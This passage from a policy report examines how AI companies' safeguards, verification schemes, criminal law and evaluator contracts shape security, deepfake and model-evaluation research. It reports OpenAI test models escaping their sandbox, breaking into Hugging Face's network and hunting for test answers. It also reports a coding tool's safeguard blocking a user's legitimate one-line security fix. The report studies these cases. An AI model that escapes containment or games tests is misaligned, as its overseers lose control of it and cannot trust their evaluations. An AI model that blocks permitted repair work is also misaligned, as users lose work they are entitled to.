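- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

Under such a scale, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. Researchers who found a jailbreak could estimate how urgently a company would respond. The proposal commits Anthropic only to acting immediately on the most severe cases, and it does not bind any government. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it would notify the US government of significant ones.

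### Verified access

Safeguards of this kind treat all users alike until the company knows who they are. Two programmes let people in security identify themselves in return for fewer blocks. One of them, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only tier. OpenAI still forbade data theft, malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing.

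In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program for professionals who do vulnerability research, penetration testing (simulated attacks authorized by the owner) or red teaming. Verification is separate from Project Glasswing and did not give access to Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it said that cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations could apply for access to that model.

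The conditions for verification put some honest people off. A software engineer who writes as techtipsy asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from making the repair. He writes in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that applying for verification would have meant waiting several business days, submitting an identity card or passport, and losing any exemption from data retention. Anthropic might still have refused him. His post is one angry account, but a safeguard should ideally have let him repair his own product.

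Data retention can matter more to researchers than the paperwork. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days to investigate misuse, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that it can keep them for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted the model internally for this reason. A security researcher who holds details of an unpatched flaw, or who has promised to keep a client's code confidential, might be unable to use the model even if Anthropic approved every request.

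The earlier model shows roughly when applying is worthwhile. Suppose b = 10 and c = 4, with no loss beyond the study itself. If verification cuts the chance that blocks ruin the study from 40% to 10%, the study's expected value rises from 2 to 5, so a researcher who is sure of approval should accept up to 3 in delay and trouble. If the company approves only half of the applicants, that limit falls to 1.5. Clear criteria and a deadline for answers would therefore attract more applicants even if the programme stayed just as selective.

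A reviewer or second team without the same verified status may get refusals where the original researchers got answers, so they cannot repeat the experiment. Both programmes concern cybersecurity, so they do not help someone whose questions about training AI models go to a weaker model.

### The move to open-weight models

Researchers who do not want to apply, or cannot wait, can run an open-weight model on their own computers. The best-known case began with an accident at OpenAI. Schneier explains in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the company was measuring how well two of its models could turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. It had cut off their internet access but also removed the filters that would have prevented offensive actions. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets,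 where they looked for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done in tens of thousands of automated actions. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the company tried to analyze the attack records with a commercial model, which refused on safety grounds, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attack records contain commands that an attacker would type, so a filter that looks for them will tend to block the victim too. Hugging Face knew AI well and could switch quickly, but a hospital or a small university might have had no second model ready.

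TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported in September that refusals were leading security companies to use several models at once and to run open-weight models themselves. In *The Safety Penalty*, Cisco's security research arm, Talos, advises organizations to record how often models refuse their requests and to plan accordingly. It also acknowledges that most security teams cannot afford to build and run top-tier models. Switching to open-weight models is therefore easier for large firms than for a doctoral student, who may have to settle for a smaller model and weaker results.

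Researchers can run an open-weight model without sending data off their own computers, but as with Llama 2 in jailbreak research, the findings may not apply to the products most people use. Restrictions on the leading models also make comparison harder. SecureWorld's *Alert* notes that nobody had independently verified some of Z.ai's claims to match Mythos, partly because outside researchers could use Mythos only intermittently.

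Results for the next version, GLM-5.3, need similar caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fable 5 was tested with its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 may have answered many of the questions, so GLM-5.3 would have been compared partly with the older model.

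Open-weight models may not remain an easy way for researchers to avoid vetting. The Chinese company Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners working in controlled environments. A researcher who had moved to GLM-5.2 to avoid an American company's vetting would have to pass Z.ai's to use the newer model.

### How often models block research, and why

Complaints about refusals come from people who were refused, so they cannot show how common refusals are. In one benchmark from November 2026, providers blocked only 10 of 13,500 runs. A researcher with a similar set of tasks could ignore blocks that rare and still publish a sound result. Anthropic's figures from the launch of Fable 5, which Lambert quotes, are higher but still modest, with fewer than 5% of sessions involving a switch to another model.

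Both figures are averages that depend on the mix of work sampled. If 1 session in 100 involved security research and half of those were blocked, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point. The benchmark is good evidence that safeguards do not interfere with AI testing in general. It is much weaker evidence about researchers trying to write a proof of concept, and it does not measure studies that people avoided because they expected a refusal. Refusal rates for specific kinds of security task, recorded with the date, the interface and the user's verification status, would be more informative.

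The companies accept these drawbacks because attackers use AI too, and the evidence for that grew stronger during the year. In August Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In November CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency thought AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

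The same evidence casts some doubt on how much blocking achieves. The attackers in the British report used cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and the attack on Taiwan also relied on open-source tools. Classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a person who runs an open model on their own hardware. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security specialist who warned that such an attacker has "zero visibility to any provider or defender". A company can at least monitor how people use models on its own servers, and the retained data help it do so.

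Safeguards can still delay attackers when the restricted models are better than the open ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Defenders with early access can use that time to find and repair flaws, as Mozilla did. Because of the same delay, researchers without verified access study abilities that vetted partners and the companies have already had for half a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, again describes one model for general use with safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and a Mythos version with different safeguards.

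## Deepfake research

When a company blocks security researchers' requests, they can often use an open-weight model on their own computers instead. Many deepfake researchers already work that way, but they still rely on other companies to run their code, share their models and supply examples. In the most sensitive part of the field, criminal law also applies to work on their own computers.

### What the work requires

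Deepfake detectors learn to tell real recordings from fakes by training on many examples of both. Detectors trained on older fakes often miss those from newer generators, so researchers have to keep making new fakes. FaceForensics++, a 2019 data set that many detection studies use, pairs 1,000 real YouTube clips with versions altered by four methods. A team building a successor would face different rules at each step.

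| What the team needs | Who sets the rules | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Software that makes fakes | AI developers, through terms or licences | bans on imitating people without their consent |
| Computing power | cloud services such as Google Colab, or the team's university | bans on running deepfake software |
| A place to share code and models | GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites | bans on tools for sexual deepfakes |
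| Recordings of real people | the people themselves, ethics boards, privacy law | consent, and the terms of the sites that host the recordings |
| Fakes already in circulation | social media platforms | prices and data terms such as X's |

### Computing and hosting rules

In May 2022 Google added "creating deepfakes" to the activities it forbids on Colab, a service that runs people's code on Google's computers, partly for free. The same list bans password cracking and cryptocurrency mining. Google warned people who ran DeepFaceLab, then the leading face-swapping program, that they might lose access. It said it had acted after a regular review of how people abused the service.

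Colab's ban did not define a deepfake and made no exception for research, so it covered both a student who swapped the faces of two consenting classmates to train a detector and someone making pornography. Laboratories with their own graphics processors could ignore the ban, so it affected students and others without such equipment. Detection researchers lost a free place to make fakes but no published data, because Colab runs code and does not distribute data sets.

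In 2024 GitHub adopted a narrower rule, which forbids projects designed or promoted for making non-consensual intimate images or disinformation with synthetic media. It still allows detectors, as well as general face-swapping tools whose makers do not encourage abuse. It is unclear whether researchers may publish code to show how easily an image editor can undress people, because the code does what the rule forbids even if the paper condemns that use. Enforcement has been patchy, and in January 2025 Wired found more than a dozen programs for sexual deepfakes still on the site.

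Model-sharing sites now matter more, because people can adapt a general image model to imitate one person with a small add-on file trained on a few pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026), which covers non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, cites research that found 35,000 such variants on public sites. In May 2025 Civitai, one of the largest of these sites, banned models that reproduce real people, after pressure from payment companies. The ban applies whatever a researcher's purpose. 404 Media reported that people had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face by July. Sites like Hugging Face generally prohibit models that can produce child abuse imagery, but enforcement varies, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff et al., 2026).

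Researchers had measured the trade in these files from the download counts, sample pictures and declared parent models that the sites display, and they lost some of this data when models moved. Mai and colleagues point out that such signals disappear once people switch to private forums and messaging channels. Removing models that harm people is worth this loss, and a site could reduce it by keeping records of what it deletes.

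Researchers who release their own image model may also face criminal liability if users make child abuse imagery with it, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026).

### Testing for child abuse imagery in the United States

A tester can find out whether a model will help with a scam by asking it to and recording the answer. Testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime if the model does produce it.

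The exact scope of the federal ban is uncertain. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child, and Congress rewrote the law the next year. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, which Mai and colleagues call a contextual judgment. A tester cannot make that judgment before the image exists, and federal law has no exemption for good-faith tests. An AI company's safe harbor does not protect testers from prosecution, since a company cannot waive criminal law. The terms of all six AI services that Pandit and colleagues examined make the user solely responsible if an illegal image appears by accident.

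Kale and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, describe who may hold child abuse images and who may generate them. Reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, may hold the images and train detection software on them. They may not generate new ones, so they cannot directly test whether a model will produce them. Only law enforcement may run such tests, and it may lack the money or expertise. AI developers therefore rely on stand-in tests or avoid testing.

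Stand-ins can show how a model combines ideas. Kale and colleagues trained image models on people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses, but no picture showed both. After training on 750 pictures of people in glasses, a model combined the two features in about 0.1% of its images. After 1,000 pictures, the figure was 1.5%. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University described a related experiment. Her team had removed about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. A developer who deletes most of the risky pictures therefore cannot assume the model is safe.

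These experiments cannot show how often a model would produce actual abuse imagery. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent such material differently from the stand-ins, and that offenders may adapt models in ways the experiments do not reproduce. Researchers could then overstate how well a safeguard works or miss how it fails.

The law has also pushed researchers toward methods that never produce an image. Mai and colleagues describe one in which researchers feed random noise through a model with a suspect add-on, record the model's internal values, and use them to classify the add-on. A hosting site could check uploads this way without exposing its staff to abuse images. But researchers need abusive add-ons to develop and validate the method, and Kale and colleagues note that looking for such models may put researchers at risk.

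The companies publish little of their own testing. Kale and colleagues checked the published documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Among the other nine, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child abuse imagery. The other companies may have run tests without publishing them. Mithani found that few companies discuss this work, possibly because they fear legal consequences.

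### Pfefferkorn's proposal

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who warned in 2020 about the legal risks of bug bounties, has argued for changing the law. She and her colleagues conducted 52 interviews with educators, platform staff, police, legislators and victims between June 2024 and May 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Student Misuse of AI-Powered Undress Apps*. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* lists among the study's main findings that legal risk hinders red teaming at mainstream AI companies. The study dealt largely with "nudify" apps in schools, and only some interviewees could speak about testing models, so it shows that the problem exists but not how many tests companies dropped.

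David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team would do more red teaming if it could, but that there was "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Thorn relies on partners who can legally hold the material to tell it how well its detection software works, which slows development.

Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for these tests. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, as it did for security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for more than a few. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing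 from its law on possession, but the exemption gives no protection against federal charges.

To stop abusers from posing as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would protect the people best placed to fix a model, but not a university team that wanted to test it without the company's agreement, so the company would still decide which outsiders could do the work.

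Some in Congress object that the change would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. In January 2026 Pfefferkorn called in *The New York Times* for immediate hearings. But when Mai and colleagues reviewed the law that November, the United States still had no exemption.

### The British testing defence

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved bodies run these tests. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that developers and public safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy". The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The foundation, which works to find and remove child abuse imagery online, supported the plan. Digital Watch's *UK moves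 to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted testing to be mandatory.

The resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers testing whether technology can produce prohibited images and investigating whether someone has adapted it to do so. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. The government also planned an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

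The defence does not protect anyone yet. The relevant sections took effect on June 29, 2026, but they only let the government create the defence through regulations. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in November that it was not operational. A British university that wants to run these tests has to wait, and does not know what the conditions will be or whether the government would accept it.

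The Act's defence can cover making fake intimate images of adults, but its list of offences omits a new one, in force since the same day, that targets the tools people build to make those images. An authorized tester might therefore have a defence for making the image but not for everything they do with the tool. Ministers can close this gap by amending the list.

### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and post the results publicly. Grok's account posted an apology for "a failure in safeguards". When Reuters asked xAI about it, the company's automatic reply was "Legacy Media Lies", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*.

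The company gave outside researchers little help in measuring the scale of the problem. X charged for its data, xAI told people who reported flaws that they did so at their own risk, and nobody could lawfully test Grok by asking it for the worst images. But Grok posted its images as public replies, so researchers could collect the ones other people had requested.

AI Forensics, a Paris-based nonprofit, analyzed about 20,000 Grok images from the week after December 25. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Davidson and colleagues wrote soon afterwards that Grok had generated at least 20,000 sexualized images since December 25, a figure they took from another source without explaining how it was calculated. It matches the size of the AI Forensics sample, so it may be the number of images examined rather than the number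 of sexualized ones.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued in 2023, made a larger estimate. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days and extrapolated to about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Judging a person's age in a synthetic picture adds an error that is harder to calculate. The estimate also did not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok had made from text alone, and it missed images that users made in private.

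These counts helped establish the scale of the harm, but only after it had happened. In January xAI restricted the feature, and some countries banned the chatbot. Pfefferkorn argued in her *New York Times* article that current law deters companies from running the tests that could prevent such failures. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post on the article, expresses doubt that xAI wanted a safer model.

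The law on child abuse imagery cannot explain why Grok undressed adults, because xAI could have tested Grok on photographs of consenting adults with little legal risk. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate images of adults, but not to create or possess them. Outsiders have run comparable tests on other products. Mai and colleagues describe an audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng of 155 face-swapping services, 70% of which complied with requests to make nude images.

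### How many studies people abandoned

There is little evidence that researchers have abandoned deepfake studies. Rust-Smith described tests that Thorn does not run, and the Stanford interviews suggest that AI companies also leave some tests undone. Boucher, an independent researcher who works with generative AI, told the US Copyright Office that the lack of a safe harbor had "a real chilling effect" on red teaming for problems such as non-consensual content. But he was supporting the exemption that the Office refused in 2024, and his letter documents a case he did investigate. No survey has counted cancelled deepfake projects the way the Coalition for Independent Technology Research counted cancelled Twitter projects.

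There is even less evidence about the effects of the hosting rules. Colab's ban probably ended some student projects, but no detection researchers are known to have lost a published tool or data set because of the rules. Mai and colleagues call research on intimate and child abuse imagery sparse compared with other work on online safety. They attribute this to the legal barriers, differing legal definitions and the work's effect on researchers' welfare, so the shortage cannot be attributed to the law alone.

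Researchers also have good reasons to withhold some results. Publishing a detector may show offenders how to evade it. Warning the company before publishing, as security researchers do, does not help when the company runs a nudification service. Such a company profits from the ability the researchers found and would use the warning to hide.

### The victims' case against a broad exception

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). Many show real children. A British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

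Deepfake testing can itself do harm, whereas in most AI testing the danger is that somebody will misuse the result. A new image of a victim is a further violation even if only the tester sees it. A broad research exception would let many more people make such images, including some abusers with a plausible project description. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the material may make abuse seem normal to offenders and lower their inhibitions, so a leak from a laboratory could also harm children who do not appear in it.

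Mai and colleagues give the example of a woman who suspects that a model on a hosting site can make intimate images of her. The simplest way for the site to check her complaint is to run the model and compare the results with her photograph, but this would create more of the images she wants to stop. Researchers are looking for ways to recognize a person's likeness from the model's files alone, and they can develop these methods using consenting adults in place of victims. Children cannot consent, so even supporters of testing for child abuse imagery want to confine it to a few vetted institutions.

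## Contracts that let a lab review what evaluators publish

AI companies give a few vetted organizations access to models, records and staff that the public never sees. These evaluators run little risk of being banned or sued for their tests, because the company has invited them. In return, they sign contracts that let the company read their reports in advance, remove confidential material and sometimes delay publication. The main evaluators in 2026 are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what the most capable models can do, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers.

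### Why evaluators accept the terms

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what testers miss when they get only the finished model. Companies often use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that pursues the wrong goals could do damage in that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. In Apollo's main example, OpenAI's test models escaped into Hugging Face's network, and the escape began too early in development for a test of the final version to catch.

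This access used to come with strict conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their results for research and academic publication only if the use was non-commercial, disclosed nothing confidential and had OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included the tester's own work product, the outputs of any model that was not public on the proposed publication date, and the terms of the contract itself. A tester who finished before the launch therefore had to wait or ask for an exception. In another extract, most confidentiality duties ended after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

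OpenAI offered to pay all its testers and never made payment depend on the results. It said it reviewed drafts to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. An evaluator could see from the start that the terms were strict, but could not predict whether OpenAI would approve a particular paper.

Evaluators also restrict information internally. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, and they use codenames for them. This protects METR's access, but it also prevents many of its staff from checking their colleagues' work.

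### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on September 12. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

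OpenAI followed on November 16 with four agreements, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes their internal workings. Each has its own task. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

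Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the pilot's terms in detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms. The table compares both with the terms METR described for its first long assessment at Anthropic, published in November.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may remove | any non-public information | it may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | it may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
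| Other limits on publication | none described | no results on models used only inside OpenAI | nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | what access it asked for and did not get, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

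The biggest change from the 2025 extracts is in the last row. The old contract barred evaluators from revealing its terms, so readers could not know what a report left out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

Some limits on publication are more predictable than others. Transluce knows from the start that it cannot publish results on internal-only models, so it can spend most of its six weeks on released ones. Apollo's researchers may learn something important in a conversation and find out only afterwards whether OpenAI will confirm it. This resembles the hold-up problem in DJI's bounty, because the company decides after the work is done. Apollo does at least have the right to tell readers that OpenAI declined.

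OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on principles the company had issued in September that give a developer time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, but they matter more when the finding concerns a decision to train or release a model, since the company may have made that decision by the time the report comes out.

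### Disputes, changes and withdrawn access

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact there, then to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, is independent of the managers who want a passage removed but is still part of OpenAI. It will also get the unredacted report, so at least some people with power over the company will see the evidence.

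Transluce has a reason not to annoy OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the original terms, and it approved the individual staff members in advance. Transluce lists no protection against OpenAI ending the pilot early. Both sides also intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

It is unclear whether any company has changed an evaluator's terms midway. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that OpenAI had "narrowed" Apollo's four-month pilot, and that the limits might prevent a definite finding. But Apollo had already mentioned "scoped rules of access" when it announced the pilot in November, so the article may be describing limits that Apollo accepted at the start.

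Many researchers object to those starting limits. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said the program fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and the fact that it hired them voluntarily, but he thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

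Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its supervisor home after a bad report, because the supervisor's authority comes from the law, while METR's comes from an agreement. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

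One case is evidence against the fear that evaluators who criticize a lab will lose access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared elsewhere since the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any outsider had previously announced having. A company that cares about its reputation for safety may benefit from continuing to work with a critic. But this is one company and one evaluator, and METR had agreed with the report's most important conclusion.

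### What METR could and could not publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

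METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. One important measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

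METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

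That is a lot to remove for a company that had promised narrow redactions three weeks earlier. The work began two months before the promise, so older terms may have applied. "Narrow" can also describe the reason for a redaction rather than its size. If Anthropic removes only what would help competitors, and the best evidence about the speed of its research would help them, it can keep the promise and still remove most of the evidence.

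METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss larger. Readers lose little by trusting someone else to report a clear-cut measurement, but here a second analyst might have reached 1.4 from the same data, and nobody outside can check.

The same access also let METR make a correction that no one without the private version of Anthropic's August risk report could have made. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators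 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Review can change both a lab's report and the evaluator's assessment of it before anyone outside sees them. In a 2025 pilot, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and asked for more evidence, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. The revisions probably improved both documents, but this process could also soften criticism. METR handled this better with Anthropic's February 2026 report. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, included an appendix on the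 differences, and recommended that people read the original.

### Confidentiality in the labs' bounties

People who join a lab's invitation-only bounty have accepted similar secrecy with fewer rights. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions on biological and chemical dangers. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There is a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, since few prompts could be more dangerous. But the agreement also covered findings that would not help anyone build a weapon, such as how many participants succeeded or how long it took them.

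Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company and sets no deadline for permission to publish. Researchers who report a flaw this way have usually done the work on their own initiative, without the privileged access that Transluce or METR received, so they give up some control over publication and get less in return. A doctoral student who reports a flaw cannot tell when a thesis chapter about it can appear.

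### Standard terms for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published the best-developed proposal for evaluators' contracts in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as outsiders using secure access to non-public information to check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have first-hand experience of these contracts and would gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, rarely publish the terms, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

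Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping for an agreeable auditor. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report.

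They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but this is not yet technically possible. Because companies keep changing their models, an audit would also list the assumptions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold.

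The agreements of late 2026 meet some of these recommendations. Transluce's full report will go to a board committee, and it will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But each evaluator still negotiated its own terms, so Apollo has explicit protection against redaction of unfavorable findings, while Transluce lists no such clause.

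### Trade secrets and the next contract

Companies have good reasons to read a report before it comes out. An evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards may have instructions that would help an attacker, and details of training methods or computing power are very useful to rivals. Without a right of review, companies would probably share much less with outsiders. The public would then have seen neither METR's estimate nor its correction of the August report.

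The trade-secret argument is weaker when the reader is not a competitor. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that wanting to keep secrets from competitors did not rule out showing the report to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. The report could leak, but parliaments handle secret documents in other fields.

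Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the comparison with auditing works yet. Accountants can check a company's books in private because their profession has agreed on what counts as a profit, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system. She argues that the field cannot develop such standards if it has to rely on judgments whose basis it cannot see. This is the best argument against broad redaction rights, because it holds even if every evaluator is honest and independent.

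Selective publication is harder to demonstrate, because an evaluator who depends on a company's cooperation can leave out a harsh finding without any clause requiring it. Suppose publishing the finding is worth 2 to the evaluator and losing the company's cooperation would be a loss of 20. The evaluator then does better to withhold the finding if the chance of losing that cooperation is above one in ten. If evaluators complete ten assessments, find serious problems in four and leave two of those four unpublished, readers will see serious problems in two of eight reports, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%.

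METR's procedures show how much evaluators depend on companies' goodwill. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved any non-public information in the report, received a draft a week before publication and could withdraw quietly. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, it knew of none that were important to its conclusions. The option to withdraw quietly makes it easier for a company to agree to take part, but it also means that a published list of participants may leave out a company that did not like the direction of the assessment.

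## Protecting work already under way (grandfathering)

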